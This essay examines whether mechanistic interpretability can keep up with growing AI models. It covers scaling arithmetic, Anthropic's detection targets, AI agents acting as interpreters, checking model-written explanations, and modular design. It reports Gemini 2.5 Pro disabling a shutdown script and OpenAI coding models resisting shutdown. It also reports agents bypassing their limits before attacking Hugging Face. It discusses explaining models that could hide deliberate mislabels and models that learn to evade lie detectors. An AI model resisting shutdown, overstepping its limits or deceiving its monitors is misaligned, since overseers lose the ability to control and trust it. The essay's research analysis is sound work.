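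The team sometimes explains a model's behaviour without examining its internals. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both obey, although its behaviour had looked like an attempt to survive. When the team stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. The explanation took little work to find, and this experiment supported it. However, other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

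In a strict sense, the pragmatists have given up on complete reverse-engineering, as they acknowledge. But they don't claim to have shown that it is impossible, and they want some researchers to continue with it. Their main argument is that advanced AI may arrive soon and that partial understanding is already useful, which doesn't address whether the partial findings add up to an understanding of the whole network. They come closer to conceding that the findings don't add up when they describe networks as having a long tail of messy rules, because such a tail would keep a collection of clear findings from becoming complete. But they are describing how networks look after several years of work, not arguing that the tail will always resist explanation.

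Nanda thinks that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a great help if other methods filled the gaps. Taken literally, this means missing about a fifth of them. An airline would benefit from employing an inspector who missed a fifth of the faults, but it wouldn't rely on that inspector alone. Pursuing the pragmatic goal can therefore improve forecasts, explanations and repairs, but the bound has to come from elsewhere.

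One critic of the team's new strategy objected that important discoveries rarely come from people who plan for them to be useful, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would lead to. The team accepts that this may be true, though its members disagree about it to some extent. But it argues that researchers already find open-ended work more attractive than they should, so the typical researcher should shift toward practical work. The critic and the team could both be right, because their advice is about how a field should divide its effort, and a field can pursue several kinds of work at once.

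### Evidence that would change minds

Goodfire could test the compounding argument with its present tools. Researchers could label a random half of a model's neurons, then measure how much labelled neighbours improve the description of each remaining neuron and how many experiments each description takes. If the hundred-thousandth neuron takes as much work as the first, or if its description is no more accurate, Cammarata's jigsaw comparison is wrong. The test should include a model that Goodfire did not choose because, as testingthewaters points out, no one outside the leading AI companies knows whether the results apply to commercial models whose designs are secret.

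Two teams could also label the same neurons from different collections of text. The result depends on how often both mislabel the same neuron, and the 50-label calculation gave 88% when the teams' errors were separate and 35% when they shared a few. An outside experiment would have to settle each disputed label, because agreement between the teams is weak evidence that a label is correct.

To test Nanda's argument, someone could train a model to misbehave through a combination of neurons that all have harmless labels. One group of investigators would get the model and a complete map of its labelled neurons, and another would get only the model. If the first group found the fault much more often, sceptics would have to accept that a map of the parts reveals something about the network beyond its individual parts. If both groups did equally badly, optimists would have trouble explaining the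 use of a map with 90% of the neurons labelled. Unlike AuditBench, the experiment would need some models with no planted fault.

Gao's readable GPT-1 would be the most direct evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that it was small, but they could no longer say that no network trained on ordinary text has an account that people can use. The evidence would be much weaker if the readable version reached the same loss as the original by different methods. The pragmatists have said they would be persuaded by a complicated method that clearly beats simple ones on a task that matters.

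## Whether understanding can catch up with models that keep growing

Fully understanding GPT-1 would be a scientific milestone, but OpenAI released it in 2018 and hardly anyone relies on it now. Given enough time, researchers might be able to explain any particular model and still never understand the one people are using. Whether they catch up with the newest model depends on how good their methods are and how quickly companies replace it.

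### A falling share of a growing total

Suppose the newest model has 10 million parts and researchers can explain 1 million of them. Each year the number of parts in the newest model quadruples, while the number researchers can explain doubles.

| Year | Parts in the newest model | Parts researchers can explain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 1 million | 10% |
| 1 | 40 million | 2 million | 5% |
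| 2 | 160 million | 4 million | 2.5% |
| 3 | 640 million | 8 million | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2,560 million | 16 million | 0.6% |

In the fourth year researchers finish explaining the original model. They know sixteen times as much as they did at the start, yet they understand a much smaller share of the newest model. If their output grows by a factor r each year and the models grow by a factor m, then

share after t years = share today × (r / m)^t.

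They catch up only if r is larger than m. In the example, a one-time breakthrough that made them ten times as productive would delay the decline by about 3.3 years.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that researchers start again with each model. They would have much less to do if many parts recurred from one model to the next, as curve detectors do in image networks. The real quantities are very uncertain. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. That would put the share found so far at about 3% or less.

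Researchers also have little time before each release. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets, warns that applying interpretability to a new frontier model may take longer than the initial release date allows. Some models never reach outside researchers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic had a model by August 2026 that was somewhat more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 and that it planned to use only internally.

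### The 2027 target

In the same 2025 essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He had in mind something like a brain scan. Developers would scan a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, treat any they found with further training, and scan the model again.

The target was more ambitious than his forecast. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan for even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. The scan might therefore come several years too late, which is why he described the situation as a race. He supported export controls on chips partly because a lead of a year or two over China might give interpretability time to mature.

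It is hard to say what would count as meeting the target. To know whether a scan detects most problems, a developer would need to count the ones it missed. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so the best available test is to plant some and see how many the scan finds. In AuditBench, the largest such test so far, tools that read activations usually did worse than well-designed prompting.

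In February 2026 Anthropic set itself an easier goal. By 1 October it would use interpretability in its alignment assessments, which are checks for harmful tendencies, to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". A tool that revealed one extra problem in a hundred might meet that goal. Even so, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the goal, and high confidence in the rest.

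In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included evidence from it. The company had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which alignment goals work best. The goal also covered other things, such as keeping Claude's published principles up to date, so retiring it was not an admission that interpretability had failed. However, none of the roadmap's remaining goals is about interpretability, and Anthropic has not estimated what share of problems its methods detect.

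Its methods also cover only part of each model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with a sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These are useful to look for, but examining one layer falls far short of scanning the whole model. Interpretability has become a normal part of checking new Claude models since Amodei announced the target, but there is no good evidence that it detects most problems.

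### Whether size makes a network harder to read

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap may widen as models grow, because models develop kinds of reasoning that nobody can yet trace. The simplest reason to expect this is that larger networks have more parts and seem to use them. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024) reports that the share of weights researchers could remove without harming performance hardly changed with size, even though the widest network was 50 times as wide as the narrowest.

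The number of necessary weights therefore grows much faster than the width of the layers. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them, and 100,000 remain if 90% can be removed. Layers 50 times as wide have 2.5 billion connections, of which 250 million would remain. However, the experiments did not use language models, and necessary weights need not be hard to explain, since thousands of them might follow one pattern.

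The evidence from language models is slightly more favourable. In the Gemma 3 family, inneratom-ai found that the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one did, but about twenty times as many of them for each token. The total work is roughly

number of parts × work per part,

so each neuron in the largest model would have to be about twenty times as easy to explain for the work to stay the same.

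Longer tasks add to the work even if the network stays the same size. Circuit tracing explains one token at a time, and many of the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face were millions of tokens long. At an hour per token, a researcher would need about 500 working years to trace a million-token transcript. In practice she would trace only the important steps, and the agent's written reasoning, though possibly incomplete, could help her find them. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same agent could have taken many other paths. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire lists long runs among the unsolved problems and acknowledges that researchers have done little work on them.

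Cammarata argues the opposite, because the neurons in his larger image networks covered narrower concepts. Narrower neurons are easier to describe accurately, and switching one off should disturb less of the network. He also says that dense models, mixture-of-experts models and models with trillions of parameters look roughly similar in his audits. There is much less evidence for the largest language models than for the image networks, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

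His best experiment also doesn't really test the effect of size, because the retrained InceptionV1 became readable through improvements to its architecture, with no extra neurons. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep layers learn, not to make them easier to interpret. His networks were broadly readable at every size he tried, so a larger network mainly gave him more neurons with narrower meanings. Fifty neurons for different kinds of car may each be clearer than one general car neuron, but labeling them all takes more work.

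*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports a more careful measurement, based on experiments with human participants. Across a varied set of image models, it found no effect of model size or training data size on how interpretable the models were. This conflicts less with Cammarata's results than it may seem to, since he changed the design as well as the size. Both findings concern image networks, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with people across a large range of language models. Growth by itself probably does little to make individual neurons clearer or more confusing, but it greatly increases the number that need explaining.

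### Using AI agents as interpreters

People can't label billions of parts by hand, so the argument for catching up relies on automation and on the hope that more capable models will also be better at explaining other models. The ideal test of these explanations uses networks whose workings somebody already knows.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers built from short programs and then retrained to have more natural weights. Because they had the programs, they knew what each of the 163 components was for. For example, one network reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, using one component to detect each x and another to average the results.

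For each component, an AI agent inspects the activations, proposes a function, designs an intervention to test it, and tries again if the test fails, up to three times. It then assigns the component one of five general roles and works out what the whole network does. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four models. They also tested the three strongest of these models on ten components that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, uses or appears to use to add three numbers.

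| Model running the agent | Role correct | Whole task correct | Code ran without error | Llama components fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The figures for roles are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and an agent that always guessed that role would be right 44% of the time. Gemini's result is the most worrying. It described the most tasks correctly on the small networks but failed on the real one because it mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that a good score on artificial circuits doesn't guarantee a good score on natural ones. Newer models may do better. The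 experiment also gave the agents the circuit, so it did not test whether they could find it.

Most failures came from testing the hypotheses rather than inventing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without their procedure. It got the whole task right as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. An agent can therefore give a correct explanation without any evidence from inside the model.

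In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found similar trouble with circuits that human experts had already explained. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, produced explanations for six such circuits that looked competitive with the experts'. But when they asked Claude about the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, it could list the components and their functions from memory. To see how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed increasing proportions of scrambled values into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially only when scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, though it may have filled gaps from memory.

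The experts were also sometimes wrong. They had said that one attention head attended to the previous token, but in a broader sample of 150 texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. More freedom to choose experiments didn't consistently help the agent. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The size of the change gives a distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is

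(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 for a tight, separate group and negative for a head in the wrong group. Random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, the experts' groups scored 0.02 to 0.21, and the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07. Even the experts' scores are low, so either the measure is noisy or the heads don't fall into neat groups. The test also can't tell whether the agent has described a group correctly. Two heads might belong together and both have the wrong label.

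Anthropic has had more success automating research on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In 2026 its *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's agents had outperformed human researchers on this problem. Researchers can measure how well the trained model performs, but there is no comparable score for explanations of neurons that everyone accepts, so an agent has a less definite goal.

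### Trusting an explanation written by another model

Using one poorly understood model to explain another may leave people with two systems they don't understand. Barez and colleagues point out that a single explaining model can repeat the same mistake across every feature it labels, whereas human researchers are at least somewhat independent of one another. The model may also report mainly the results that worked, or tell its users what they seem to want to hear. If developers use its explanations to improve the next explaining model, the errors can reinforce themselves. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability's robustness to deception as low.

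They recommend that human experts check a random sample, for example 5% of the explanations, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged. For a million explanations, that would be 50,000 checks. At five minutes each, they would take one person about two years of full-time work, which a large company could afford. Such a sample would give a very good estimate of the average error rate, but it would often miss a small number of deliberate errors. If the explaining model had mislabelled ten crucial neurons to hide something, the chance that the sample would miss all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

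Barez and colleagues therefore also suggest repeating the work with different models, testing it by intervention, and planting misleading mechanisms to see whether they fool the system. Different models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

The problem is serious but not hopeless, because checking an explanation can be much easier than finding it. If an agent claims that a neuron cancels a count, a short program that people can read can change the neuron and compare the output with the prediction, so people don't have to trust the agent. A simple checker can likewise verify a compact proof, whoever wrote it. But the agent should not choose its own tests, since it could pick ones its explanation is likely to pass. Most explanations of large models are also still too vague to check this way, because a label such as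 "strategic manipulation" does not imply an exact output.

### Building in modules

Engineers usually divide a complicated machine into modules and specify what may pass between them, rather than finishing the machine and then working out what its parts do. The designer of a laptop's screen needs to know what voltage and signals it will receive, but not how the battery's chemistry works.

Dividing a system into modules keeps the work of understanding it manageable as it grows. In a system of 1,000 parts where any part may affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs of parts. If engineers divide the parts into 20 modules of 50 that interact only through their interfaces, there are 24,500 pairs of parts inside the modules and 190 pairs of modules, or 24,690 in total. Doubling the number of modules roughly doubles this total, to 49,780. Without modules, doubling the number of parts would roughly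 quadruple the number of pairs, to about two million.

A transformer's layers and blocks aren't modules in this sense, because any later block can read what an earlier one adds to the residual stream, and nobody specifies what the numbers it adds must mean. Mixture-of-experts models don't solve this, since training determines what each expert does.

Developers could instead train networks to have fewer connections, as OpenAI did with its sparse language models, but such models need far more computing for the same performance. No one has shown that a readable design can compete with an ordinary leading model. A company that accepted a large handicap would also have to hope that its competitors did the same. Cammarata's image networks offer some hope that readability needn't be a large handicap, because engineers already wanted the changes that made them readable.

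Goodfire proposes to keep ordinary networks but control what they learn from each example. A model trained on correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate will get better at mathematics but also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire uses autoencoder features to separate the two effects, and wants developers to be able to keep the first and reject the second. Removing the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model learns the habit another way. Goodfire claims that other algorithms avoid this, but it develops the technology and has an interest in its success. It concedes that its current techniques handle relatively simple behaviours, that the meanings of a network's components can drift during training, and that it still needs to learn how well the techniques work as models grow.

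The approach also makes it harder to use interpretability as an independent check. If developers train a model against a detector for lying, the model may learn to evade the detector instead of not to lie. Goodfire suggests using one set of methods for training and another for testing. That would help if the two sets fail in different ways, which developers would have to show.

Another option is to leave the network unreadable and put it inside a modular system. A shop could let a chatbot propose refunds and have a short, ordinary program reject any above £50. No single refund could exceed £50, however large the network became. But the limit covers only actions that go through the program, and companies increasingly want agents that can write code and use the internet. Such agents may also bypass their limits, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face.
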